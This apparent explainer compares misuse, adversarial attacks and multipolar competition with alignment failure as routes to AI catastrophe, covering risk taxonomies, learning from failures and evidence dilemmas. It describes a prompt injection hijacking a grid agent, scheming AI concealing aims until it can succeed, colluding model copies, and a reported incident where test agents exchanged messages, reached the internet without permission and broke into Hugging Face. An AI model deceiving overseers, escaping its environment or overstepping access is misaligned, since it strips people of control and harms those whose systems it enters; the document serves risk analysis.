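# Misuse, attacks on AI systems and competition between many actors, compared with alignment failure as routes to AI catastrophe

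## What are the main ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe?

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) studies how advanced AI systems could cause millions of deaths or permanently end humanity's control over its future. In the best-known scenarios, an AI system turns against the people who built it. Even without such a system, people could use an obedient AI as a weapon, attackers could make someone else's AI serve their goals, and competition could push rival companies or states into dangers that all of them would rather avoid.

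The concern is mainly about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) use history to support taking that comparison seriously. Hundreds of thousands of years passed between the first humans and the agricultural revolution, thousands of years passed between the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and only a few centuries have passed since. Hendrycks and his colleagues think the next great acceleration could come soon if the gaps keep shrinking, and that AI is an increasingly plausible cause of it. So few transitions are weak evidence about timing, but they illustrate how large a change "transformative" refers to.

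Definitions of catastrophe differ in how much harm they require. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets it much higher, at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected, and uses a separate term, "existential", for harm from which humanity could never recover. The lower threshold (millions of deaths, or a lasting loss of humanity's control over its future) includes both kinds of disaster. Survivors of a disaster that kills millions can still change course, but as Grey and Segerie point out, humanity cannot learn from an existential disaster, whatever caused it, so the lessons have to come from smaller failures beforehand.

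### Alignment failure

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines an alignment failure, or misalignment, as an AI system knowingly acting against what its developer intended. The paper sets out how researchers at Google DeepMind would make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, where AGI means AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They use "knowingly" broadly, to include a model with an instinctive bias and a model whose training left it sincerely convinced that some harmful action is good. Their example of misalignment is an AI that gives confident answers which survive human checking, although the AI knows them to be false.

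The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a looser definition, a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. Many existing systems meet this definition. One early chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, hack and expose them, which was unintended but obvious. The catastrophic scenarios tend to assume a less visible behaviour called scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from its overseers so that it can pursue them later.

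### Pathways that need no hostile AI

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. For example, a small group that wants to start an epidemic might have money but no trained biologist, and an AI system could supply the missing expertise while following its instructions throughout. Such a motive is plausible. Hendrycks and colleagues recall Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that hoped to bring about the end of the world and killed 13 people by releasing a toxic chemical in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Misuse could also cause serious harm without mass death. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how the arrival of AGI could go badly, includes the possibility that a few people use AI to turn a democracy into an authoritarian state. Human officials sometimes leak, blow the whistle or resign when a government orders them to go after its opponents, but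 AI systems in the same jobs might not.

In an adversarial attack, someone makes an AI system serve their own ends by manipulating its inputs, tampering with its training data or stealing it. For example, a national grid operator might use an AI agent that reads messages from thousands of suppliers to balance supply and demand. A hostile state with no account on the system could plant text in one of those messages that the agent treats as an instruction, causing it to shut down power stations in midwinter even though the developer and operator both meant well.

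A multipolar scenario is a future in which several states, companies or AI systems hold power and none can dictate to the rest. Such a future need not be bad, but it can lead actors to take risks they would all prefer to avoid. Suppose two nuclear powers each run an AI early-warning system. Both would prefer to have an officer check every alarm, but the check takes minutes and each government suspects that the other has already dropped it. Both therefore drop it, and a false alarm starts a war. This is called structural risk because the harm arises from incentives and interactions among actors, and changing one actor would not have prevented it. If only one government had kept its officers, the other's false alarm could still have started the war.

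Solving alignment would not remove these dangers and might make some of them worse, because an AI that reliably does what its user wants would also be useful to a malicious user. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, treat misaligned AGI and the misuse of aligned AGI as catastrophic risks in tension with each other. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would confer, together with lower barriers to building dangerous technologies. He thinks that people who find a rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed the whole risk for that reason.

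### How researchers sort the risks

Shah and colleagues sort risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, it is the user, such as a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, it is the AI. A mistake involves no bad intent. For example, an AI agent that runs a power grid may overload a transmission line and cause an outage because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. The fourth category, structural risk, covers harm that arises from interactions between many people, organisations or AI systems, where no single one is at fault.

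Shah and colleagues group risks by intent because it largely determines what a defender should do. A developer can restrict a malicious user's access, monitor use and guard the model against theft, but if the AI itself is malicious, the developer has to treat its own system as an untrusted insider. Mistakes call for ordinary safety engineering, such as testing. The paper leaves them out because Shah and colleagues think such practices have already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely (they add that severe harm is a very high bar). It also leaves out structural risk, which often requires new norms or institutions that a developer is poorly placed to create. The plan therefore directly addresses only misuse and misalignment, two of its four areas, and not competition between developers, although Shah and colleagues expect some of their technical work to be useful to regulators.

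Part of this scheme appeared earlier, in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). (Dafoe also co-wrote the DeepMind paper.) They objected to the habit of dividing AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where people use it unethically. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and so on one person or system that should have behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structure, for situations in which the risk would stay about the same even if that one agent had behaved differently. They cite a much-debated account of the First World War in which interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, even though the railways worked as designed and nobody misused them.

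Their other main example shows how further investigation can change the label. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. The death looks like an accident if investigators examine only the car, but the engineers' decision was shaped by incentives that would have influenced anyone in their jobs.

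Hendrycks and colleagues use four headings: malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. They describe the underlying causes as intentional, structural, accidental and internal, respectively. The headings match DeepMind's fairly well except on accidents. Shah and colleagues define a mistake as an error by an AI system that did not know what its output would lead to, while Hendrycks and colleagues focus on the organisation around the system. They cite Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle as evidence that complex organisations have disasters even when nobody wants one.

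| Type of case | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person sets out to do harm with AI | Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse |
| An AI acts against its developer's intent | Accident | Rogue AIs | Misalignment |
| Rivalry pushes everyone into risk | Structure | AI race | Structural risks |
| Nobody intends or foresees the harm | Accident | Organisational risks | Mistakes |
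| A thief steals a model | Misuse, going by motive | Organisational risks | Misuse |

As the last row suggests, adversarial attacks are hard to classify when each case can have only one category, because they involve both a human culprit and a flaw in the AI system or its protection. Shah and colleagues classify them by the culprit. They count model theft as misuse, along with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Grey and Segerie also list adversarial attacks as misuse. That works well when the attacker is the user. It works less well for the hijacked power grid, because the DeepMind paper formally defines misuse as a user instructing the AI to do harm, and the grid's user is the victim. A broader definition elsewhere in the same paper, which covers any human who deliberately uses the system to cause harm, would include this case. Corrupted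 training data is even harder to classify, because the resulting model may knowingly work against its developer, as a misaligned model would, but with an aim that a person gave it.

Chin avoids this problem by describing each risk along several dimensions instead of assigning it to a single category. One dimension is intent, and another is whether the AI succeeded at something people did not want or failed at something they did want. Chin classes the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons as intentional harm through a competent system. An adversarial attack on the grid agent would combine a human's intent with an AI's failure. Engineers could learn from the flaw and repair it, as they would after an accident, but an attacker would already be looking for another.

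None of the boundaries between these categories is firm. Chin finds the categories in the literature "fairly subjective", and Shah and colleagues say that their four areas overlap and do not cover everything. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, asks whether researchers should drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. The categories are still good enough for comparing how visible different failures are and how early they appear.

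### The claim about learning from failure

Misuse, adversarial attacks and competition between many actors are usually thought to allow more learning from small failures than alignment failure does. The argument is that fraudsters and hackers try things on a small scale all the time, so defenders see what they did and respond, whereas an AI that hides its aims may reveal nothing until it is too late. This comparison is inferred from arguments that mostly concern alignment alone, and no single author defends the whole argument.

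*Why deceptive alignment matters for AGI safety*, an essay on AI systems that pass every check while pursuing some other goal, comes closest to stating this. When a product visibly fails its customers, the developer loses money, and "the error feedback is fast enough to be noticed". A deceptive system could work well for a couple of years before it did anything strange, by which time the company responsible might no longer exist. In the essay's example, developers ask an AI to find a cure for a disease, but it really wants paperclips. They would stop it and look for the error in its training if it collected paperclips openly, but would give it more resources if it faked progress on the cure and asked for them. The essay compares only open and concealed misalignment and does not discuss terrorists or arms races, so the wider claim also requires that the other pathways resemble open misalignment.

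*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that humanity probably survives if alignment can be solved the way engineers solve problems in most fields, by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. Most scenarios in which humanity does not survive are therefore ones where this loop breaks, for example because the AI deceives people or its capabilities jump suddenly. Todd, in *Why AI won't do what we want by default*, likewise warns that people may not get the chance for trial and error that they had with earlier technologies.

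The two essays disagree, though, about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people judge a model's outputs and training favours the ones they judge well. *Why deceptive alignment matters for AGI safety* cites OpenAI's use of the method on GPT-3, an early language model, as a case where quick feedback led to a repair. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that the same method breaks this cycle of feedback and repair. Training removes the faults that people notice and leaves the ones they overlook, like a manager who pays programmers for fewer error messages and gets software that fails silently. If this is right, a developer can collect a great deal of feedback and still learn less and less about the remaining faults.

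*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* also contains an example that counts against the claim. Someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works and the user shares the plans online, but nobody thought to ask whether the design could easily be converted into a bomb. The AI would have answered truthfully, and it hid nothing and disobeyed nobody. Yet anyone with a garage can now build a thermonuclear weapon, and no smaller failure came first to warn people. This is a catastrophe through misuse, and iterative design fails in it as badly as in any story of deception. Shah and colleagues similarly hold that developers cannot wait for severe risks in general, including misuse, to happen before deciding what to do about them.

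*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* points out that people still learn from alignment failures short of an existential one, and might for instance catch AI systems attempting to take over. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* describes the misalignment of current models as bounded, in that a model may cheat at its task or carry it out recklessly but rarely pretends to do the task while pursuing an unrelated goal of its own. The author expects warning signs if misalignment gets worse, but doesn't rule out that scheming could emerge as models grow more capable. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a reason not to rely too heavily on such signs. As systems become better at strategy, warning shots (limited failures that reveal a danger before it becomes catastrophic) may grow rarer whether or not alignment techniques have improved, so a few quiet years could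 mean either that the problem is solved or that the systems have become better at hiding it.

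## When can people learn from small failures before a large one?

A small failure makes people safer only if someone notices it, traces it to a cause and finds a fix, and the fix reaches everyone who faces the same danger before a worse failure happens. This feedback loop has five steps, counting the small failure itself, and one unreliable step limits the whole loop. If each step happened four times out of five, independently of the rest, only about a third of dangers would go through all five.

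Several ordinary problems can prevent people from learning from small failures. The first harmful event may already be enormous. A victim of fraud may never find out that an AI system wrote the messages. Investigators may blame the wrong part, as the first commentators on the fatal Uber crash did. Some faults have no known repair, and even a known repair may not reach everyone. For instance, a company that finds a flaw in a model anyone can download cannot recall the copies.

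### How the loop works in civil aviation

Airlines have been learning from failures for decades, and two flights in 1974 illustrate all five links, including one that broke. In October, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance and descended to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles out, too early for the hilly ground below. They landed safely, then went over the approach and realised their mistake. The airline investigated, spoke to the control tower and sent its own pilots a notice, but decided no further action was needed. On 1 December, a TWA crew made the same early descent on the same approach and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. United had noticed the failure, explained it and found a remedy, but had not shared the remedy with other airlines. According to *Boeing 727-231*, a case history by the US Federal Aviation Administration,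 wider circulation of United's findings might have prevented the crash.

The crash led to changes across the industry. The FAA gave airlines until December 1975 to install ground-proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when the ground below is getting closer too fast. Crews could report their own errors to a new national reporting system, and the FAA is not allowed to use those reports in enforcement. Publishers also made minimum safe altitudes clearer on approach charts.

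The first fix was incomplete. In 1995 an American Airlines jet with a working warning system flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. That accident prompted the FAA to make an improved system mandatory in 2002. The new system compares the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the terrain, so it can warn about ground that lies ahead. The FAA credits the two generations of equipment with helping to cut crashes into terrain from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. This improvement took about three decades and many more deaths, which the industry could survive because no single crash threatened aviation as a whole.

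Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, whose work MIT News described in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, estimate that the risk of death per airline boarding has roughly halved every decade, from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal. Fatal accidents averaged one per 5.6 million flights over 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million over 2012–2016. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from learning from accidents and how much from better engineering in general. Barnett mentions technology, training and the work of regulators and investigators as causes.

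Even aviation learns imperfectly from its accidents. IATA found that governments had completed only 63% of the accident reports that an international convention required for 2019–2023, and only 19% in Africa, so many causes never become public. Fixes also spread unevenly. MIT News reported that passengers in the group of countries with the weakest safety records died 36.5 times as often per boarding in 2018–2022 as passengers in the group with the strongest.

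The worst recent breakdown was a failure to notice warnings. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided beside Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, sets out the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator that she chairs. From October 2021 to December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. An automated system flagged 874 possible risks in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classed none of them as a near midair collision, largely because they checked for rule violations rather than how close the aircraft had come to colliding. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures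 Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) adds that the FAA did not act on its own local controllers' concerns.

Homendy also describes how near misses can teach the wrong lesson. Controllers routinely relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid airliners, and some pilots habitually reported traffic in sight before they had found it. Nothing bad happened, so the practice came to seem safe. Sociologists call this "normalization of deviance", a term that dates from the Challenger space shuttle disaster. People who see a hundred close calls and no collision may conclude that the system has a comfortable safety margin, but luck could also explain the record.

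### An illustrative model

A simple model gives a feel for how much each link matters. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from data on AI. Consider every AI-related disaster that kills more than w = 100 people, and ask what share of them, p, also kills more than c = 10 million. If the sizes of disasters follow a power law with tail exponent a, then

p = (w/c)^a

When a is smaller, the tail is heavier, meaning huge events are less rare. With a = 0.5, disasters a hundred times as deadly are only ten times as rare, and p is about 1 in 316.

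Power laws produce unfamiliar patterns. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines that Americans' heights follow a power law but keep their real average. Some 180 million people would be only 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking along a line of these people would pass long runs of tiny ones and could easily conclude that giants do not exist.

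If people learn enough from each disaster to cut p by a fraction f = 0.1, the first disaster has a chance p of being the catastrophe, the second 0.9p, the third 0.81p, and so on. These terms add up to p/f, or about 0.032, so the chance of ever suffering the catastrophe is about 1 − exp(−p/f), or 3%. Without learning, the chance would reach 63% after 316 disasters and keep rising towards 100%. Roughly two-thirds of the 3% falls within the first ten disasters, when people have had few disasters to learn from.

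The result depends heavily on how many disasters people notice. If they notice only one in 100, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 96%. Although a disaster that kills more than 100 people is hard to miss, people can easily overlook AI's part in it. If people noticed every disaster but learned half as much from each, the chance would rise to only about 6%.

The calculation so far assumes that the underlying danger stays the same, but with AI it probably won't. More capable systems could raise p, the chance that a disaster becomes a catastrophe. If they multiply p by 1 + g between one disaster and the next, while learning multiplies it by 0.9, then p falls only if 0.9 × (1 + g) is less than 1. The break-even value of g is about 11%. Above that, p rises however many disasters people learn from. If people notice only one disaster in 100, the break-even value is about 0.1%.

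| Assumptions (a = 0.5 throughout) | Chance of ever suffering the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| People learn from every disaster, f = 0.1 | 3% |
| The same, with f = 0.05 | 6% |
| f = 0.1, and capability raises p by 5% per disaster | 6% |
| f = 0.1, and capability raises p by 10% per disaster | 27% |
| f = 0.1, and people notice one disaster in 100 | 96% |
| f = 0.1, and capability raises p by more than about 11% per disaster | Tends to certainty |

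The exponent *a* matters even more than any of this, and nobody knows its value for AI. Wars and terrorist attacks give some sense of the range. Clauset fitted a power law to the battle deaths in interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. His estimate corresponds to an *a* of about 0.53, close to the value above, which would make *p* about 1 in 450. (The fit covers only wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, so applying it from 100 deaths upwards extends it well below its range.) A simplified calculation in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) corresponds to an *a* of about 1.4, which would make *p* about 1 in 10 million. The same paper warns that this simple curve understates the chance of large attacks, but the gap between the two values of *p* is still very large.

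Past attackers have mostly had guns and bombs, which limit how many people one attack can kill. If AI gave attackers weapons without that limit, *a* could fall from 1.4 towards 0.5. That would multiply *p* by about 30,000 even if the number of attacks didn't rise.

### What the model assumes

In the model, small and large disasters come from the same distribution, so small ones carry information about large ones. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* offers some support for this. It finds that terrorist attacks of all sizes fit a single distribution, contrary to the conventional view that the deadliest are outliers of a different kind. But disasters that fit a single distribution can still have different causes. A bank that gets better at stopping AI-written scams has learned nothing about stopping an epidemic. If the lessons from small disasters apply only to small disasters, f is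 close to zero for the catastrophe, even while the number of small disasters visibly falls.

The model also assumes that each lesson takes effect before the next disaster and remains effective. Aviation comes close to this because its hazards, such as the mountain near Dulles, do not change in response to safety measures like the alarms airlines installed. But a hacker who finds one route blocked looks for another. An opponent who adapts in this way reverses some of each reduction in p, so the defender has to keep learning just to hold p steady.

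The model assumes that disasters arrive in random order, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. Small disasters usually come first in the model because they are far more common, and the first disaster has only a 1 in 316 chance of being the catastrophe. An actor who chooses when to act can change that order. Officers planning a coup gather support in secret and wait until they expect to win, because a failed smaller attempt would expose them and alert the government. A terrorist group with a single weapon, an AI system that hides its aims, or any other actor who gets one good chance and would lose it by failing early has the same reason to wait.

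An actor that waits before acting doesn't produce the small failures that people could learn from. Suppose that each disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming from such an actor, that these disasters are always catastrophic, and that lessons from other disasters do nothing to prevent them. Over 1,000 disasters, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is about 63%. Meanwhile, the chance of an ordinary disaster growing into a catastrophe could fall almost to zero, and the record would look like steady progress.

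A group planning a large attack cannot always stay inactive until it strikes. It may need to test its weapon, recruit helpers or buy materials, and each step can leave traces that expose it. When there are no small failures to learn from, people can learn from these traces instead, provided that someone is looking for them and understands what they mean.

### What a clean record can show

People often cite the absence of disaster so far as evidence of safety. The rule of three is a quick way to estimate how strong that evidence is. If n independent trials have produced no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is because, if each trial fails with probability q, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − q)^n, which drops to 5% when q is about 3/n. With a higher failure rate, n trials would all succeed less than one time in 20.

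*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths from the new keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate much above 3%, but not one of 2%, which would be alarming for a routine procedure. Rare dangers require far longer records, and showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without one.

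The rule also assumes that every trial carries the same risk. A surgeon's record with one technique is weak evidence of how they will do with another, and each new AI model is like a new technique. Millions of harmless conversations with a model that could not design a dangerous virus are not evidence that a successor able to design one will be safe. The trials are not fully independent either, because a million copies of one model share the same flaws. They may all behave well until some new condition makes them fail together.

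A quiet period can make a risk seem lower when it has not changed. There have been fewer large wars since the Second World War than in the decades before it, and some scholars see a lasting change in how often states fight. Clauset tested this view against a model in which the underlying risk of war never changes. He counted five wars with more than 26,625 battle deaths in the 64 years from 1940 to 2003, and the model produced a period at least that quiet 62% of the time. The pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years before it stood out clearly from chance. Clauset does not rule out a real change, but thinks it cannot have been dramatic.

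The rule of three gives a similar answer for the largest wars. About 80 years without another war on the scale of the Second World War are compatible with an annual risk of nearly 4%. Clauset's model implies about one such war every 161 years, or roughly 0.6% a year, so 80 years without one is no reason to think the risk is lower than 0.6%.

### The evidence dilemma

If learning from failures is not enough to handle the largest harms, people have to prepare for some of them without having seen smaller versions. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, a term from the first International AI Safety Report. If people prepare early, they act on limited evidence, and some of the work will turn out to be unnecessary or even counterproductive. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may not get it until the catastrophe happens.

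For most risks they favour an "observe and mitigate" strategy, in which developers release a technology in stages, watch for problems through monitoring and incident reports, and then add stricter measures aimed at whatever went wrong. Rules that come too early can do more harm than good. Their example, also from aviation, is the economic deregulation of US airlines, which brought large benefits without making flying less safe. They make an exception for severe harms, where they recommend precaution. During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation because an experiment could have ended the world.

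AI developers have no comparably reliable theory for calculating what a new model will do. Shah and colleagues therefore propose that developers work now on dangers that foreseeable improvements in AI could bring, and put off more remote ones, such as those specific to superintelligence, until there is more evidence about the capabilities involved. This approach assumes what they call approximate continuity, meaning that capabilities will not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be fast. They find it plausible that AI will speed up AI research dramatically, and in that case they would want it to speed up safety research as well.

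Continuity lets people learn from tests instead of disasters. A developer can measure whether a model is getting better at tasks a weapon-maker would need, and testers can try to get past its safeguards before criminals do. A failed test serves as the small failure in the feedback loop, without anyone having to get hurt.

Harm can rise suddenly even when capability improves gradually. A model might get slightly better every month at helping people build a weapon, with no successful attacks along the way, until the help is good enough for someone to succeed on the first attempt. Any warning would then depend on whether testers were measuring that skill and had a good idea of how much of it was enough for an attack to succeed.

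## Why might an alignment failure give less warning?

A scheming AI system has the same reason to wait as an officer planning a coup, because a failed early attempt would expose it. Training could also hide a fault in a system that has no plan to deceive anyone, and people may fail to recognise a fault that is in plain view. If so, the developer of a misaligned AI would get less warning than a bank gets of fraud, although researchers disagree about how much less.

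### Waiting for a chance to succeed

Suppose a company trains an AI system to keep its accounts, and the training accidentally gives the system a goal of its own, such as controlling as much money as possible. The system would serve that goal better by keeping honest books until it could move a large sum where no one could recover it. A system with no hidden goal would also keep honest books, so the company could not tell from a clean audit which kind it had.

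This plan requires the system to want something beyond its current task, know that people are checking it, and judge correctly when it would get away with the theft. A system that was poor at any of these would give itself away, so weaker systems should misbehave where people can still catch them. Each case caught could lead to better training methods, product recalls or new laws. Societies have held back from tempting technologies before. Nuclear accidents slowed the spread of nuclear power, and ethical objections have kept people from cloning humans.

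The clumsy attempts might not continue for long. An AI that understands why resources would be useful to it may need only a little more understanding to see why it should avoid getting caught. Concealment doesn't always require understanding. In an experiment on simulated evolution, the computer scientist Charles Ofria tested mutant organisms in isolation and deleted any that replicated faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test and start again afterwards. This required no plan, because the test removed only the fast replicators it could detect.

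Rohin Shah, the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, doubts that training will produce the long-term goals this scenario depends on. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that developers might train models on tasks lasting a week or a month, but not a year. He would therefore expect a model to learn to cheat for a high score within that period, which is very different from planning to take over the world. Short-term deceit could still generalise into something more ambitious. Shah thinks this makes catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to work on, but he has seen no convincing argument that it is the default outcome. He also accepts that an AI that knew when it had become powerful enough to succeed might do nothing suspicious until then, so safety methods have to keep working after it reaches that point.

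### Faults that training hides

Training on human approval could make faults harder to see even if no AI ever schemes. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, a 2022 essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, illustrates this with a manager who pays programmers for fewer error messages, which gives them a reason to hide errors instead of fixing them. With AI, faults can become hidden without anyone intending it. For instance, a model that loses reward for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that people detect. Wentworth thinks it quite likely that an organisation building AGI will see a real problem in advance and keep training until the problem is no longer visible.

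Retraining models that fail a test could make later test results misleading. Suppose that, of 1,000 models, 900 are sound, 50 have a fault that tests catch and 50 have a fault that tests miss. The developer retrains the 50 it caught, which repairs half of them and teaches the other half to behave well only when observed. The tests now find nothing wrong, and the number of faulty models has fallen from 100 to 75, but the number with hidden faults has risen from 50 to 75. How worried the developer should be depends largely on what share of faults retraining repairs, which it cannot learn from the same tests.

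Wentworth considers the objection that organisations hide problems from their managers all the time and this hasn't caused human extinction. He replies that wiping out humanity was very hard with twentieth-century technology. That may be right, but it only addresses how bad the outcome could be. Hidden faults in organisations often come to light when something goes wrong, and if hidden faults in AI came to light through accidents of ordinary size, people could still learn from them. There would be no warning only if the faults stayed hidden until the AI could do irreversible damage. That might happen because the AI was scheming, or because nothing triggered the faults earlier.

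*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) replies to Wentworth. It imagines an AI system about as capable as a thousand very intelligent people working together. Its developers can read its reasoning, limit the number of copies and set traps for it, and it already accepts correction in situations like those it met in training. The essay argues that even an extremely careful team probably could not improve this system step by step until it accepted correction everywhere, but that nobody can know this in advance. It offers rough guesses of a 75% chance of getting past any sudden jump in capability, 50% of getting past deception, and 30% of getting past confusion about what to aim for. Multiplied together, these give trial and error about an 11% chance of success, even in an essay that defends it.

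The author hopes, in part, that a system trained to accept correction would search its own thinking for signs of scheming and report them. A commenter objects that training can reward text that sounds like such a search but cannot directly reward the search itself, and that faking the search may be easier than doing it. The author answers that behaviour can still be evidence of what something wants. For example, to test whether beavers build dams to get rid of the sound of running water, someone can play that sound through a loudspeaker and see whether the beavers build over it. A similar test could fail on an AI because, unlike a beaver, it might know that it is in an experiment.

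### Work that people cannot judge

People can watch a dangerous process without recognizing the danger. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy's technician make gunpowder. To the lord, the procedure looks like any other strange ritual until something explodes. One adviser might tell him, correctly, that the powder will explode, while another tells him that the ritual lets the enemy see distant places. He knows too little to tell which is right, and testing the powder himself could kill him. People who ask AI systems for advice on research beyond human understanding could be in the same position.

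Wentworth gives leaded petrol as a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, but it also affected people's intelligence and aggression. No laboratory test would have revealed this harm, because it took decades of large-scale use to appear. Petrol has no goals, so this problem is not unique to alignment. People did eventually discover the harm and remove the lead, but decades would be a very long delay for a technology like AI, whose abilities change within months.

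Shah thinks researchers can start on these problems before they become dangerous. He told 80,000 Hours that people can already study how to supervise a system that is hard to check and how to interpret its internal workings, then test solutions and improve them. But he cautions that people can generally follow current models' reasoning, so methods that control these models have not yet been tested on reasoning too difficult for people to follow, which is the problem that first worried him.

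### Many copies of one model

A developer may run thousands of copies of a single model, all with the same faults. If it uses some copies to check the others, the checkers may miss the errors the others make, and might even collude with them. An ordinary company has some protection against both problems because its auditors and accountants are different people.

Running many copies can also make a fault easier to find. If a model does something alarming once in 10,000 tasks, a tester who tries 100 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing it, whereas a company that runs a million tasks should expect about 100 cases. The developer can then repair the model once and replace every copy it runs. More copies don't make the fault easier to find if they all hold back from misbehaving for the same reason, as copies of a scheming model would.

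Boaz Barak, who wrote *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, thinks that current models do not collude with one another. He considers their misalignment bounded, meaning that their failures still relate to the task they were given. He therefore trusts that a copy doing a task and a copy checking it will not both abandon their instructions for a shared secret aim. A developer can then catch more failures by adding monitors or making them stronger, but adding monitors would not help if they were colluding.

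Some people suspect that models are already colluding and are too good at it for anyone to notice. Barak, who works at OpenAI, replies that developers should watch for scheming throughout training, to have a chance of catching it while models are still bad at it. This would help if scheming emerges gradually, but it does not rule out that scheming has already emerged. Barak also accepts that testing for scheming will get harder as models improve.

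### Practising before the attempt that counts

At some point, people will for the first time rely on an AI system that could take over if it tried. If it is misaligned, they may not get a second attempt, but they can run many experiments beforehand. The first crewed Moon landing also had to work, and NASA prepared with simulators, ground tests and a flight that rehearsed almost everything except the landing. AI researchers can likewise build models with deliberate faults and test whether their methods find the faults.

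Nothing forces AI developers to finish the preparation. A rocket that is too weak will not reach the Moon, but a company can release a powerful AI without having solved alignment, and the product may appear to work very well. So even if experiments provided all the knowledge people need, they might not use it in time.

Rehearsals also help only if they resemble the real thing. Shah and colleagues expect enough resemblance because they assume approximate continuity. Their plan can tolerate surprises that are fairly small, rare and confined to a narrow skill, since a model that suddenly improves at one skill will probably still lack others it needs to do serious harm. They cite a study in which researchers predicted a model's average performance on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that went into that model.

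Performance on individual tasks is harder to predict. Shah and colleagues searched for cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in a single step and found only a few. GPT-4 made such a leap on a task called Hindsight Neglect, after an estimated tenfold increase in computing power. Shah and colleagues also note that someone outside the developer might discover a technique that makes an already released model much more capable, giving its users abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

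An AI's behaviour can change abruptly even when its capabilities grow smoothly. A scheming AI could suddenly turn on people, and a model's tendency to misbehave can also jump without any scheming. In extracts from the same interview published by the host, Rob Wiblin, Shah says that a huge, unexpected jump in capability from one model to the next is unlikely, but that a model could become much more "evil" because small changes late in training can have large effects. Continuity is therefore a better basis for predicting the next model's capabilities than its behaviour. If a developer's argument for a model's safety depends on its good behaviour, Shah wants the developer to test that behaviour before release.

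### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" for the company and the world. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access.

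The trouble began two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 12 May an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for it. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the service to exchange messages, but the people on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

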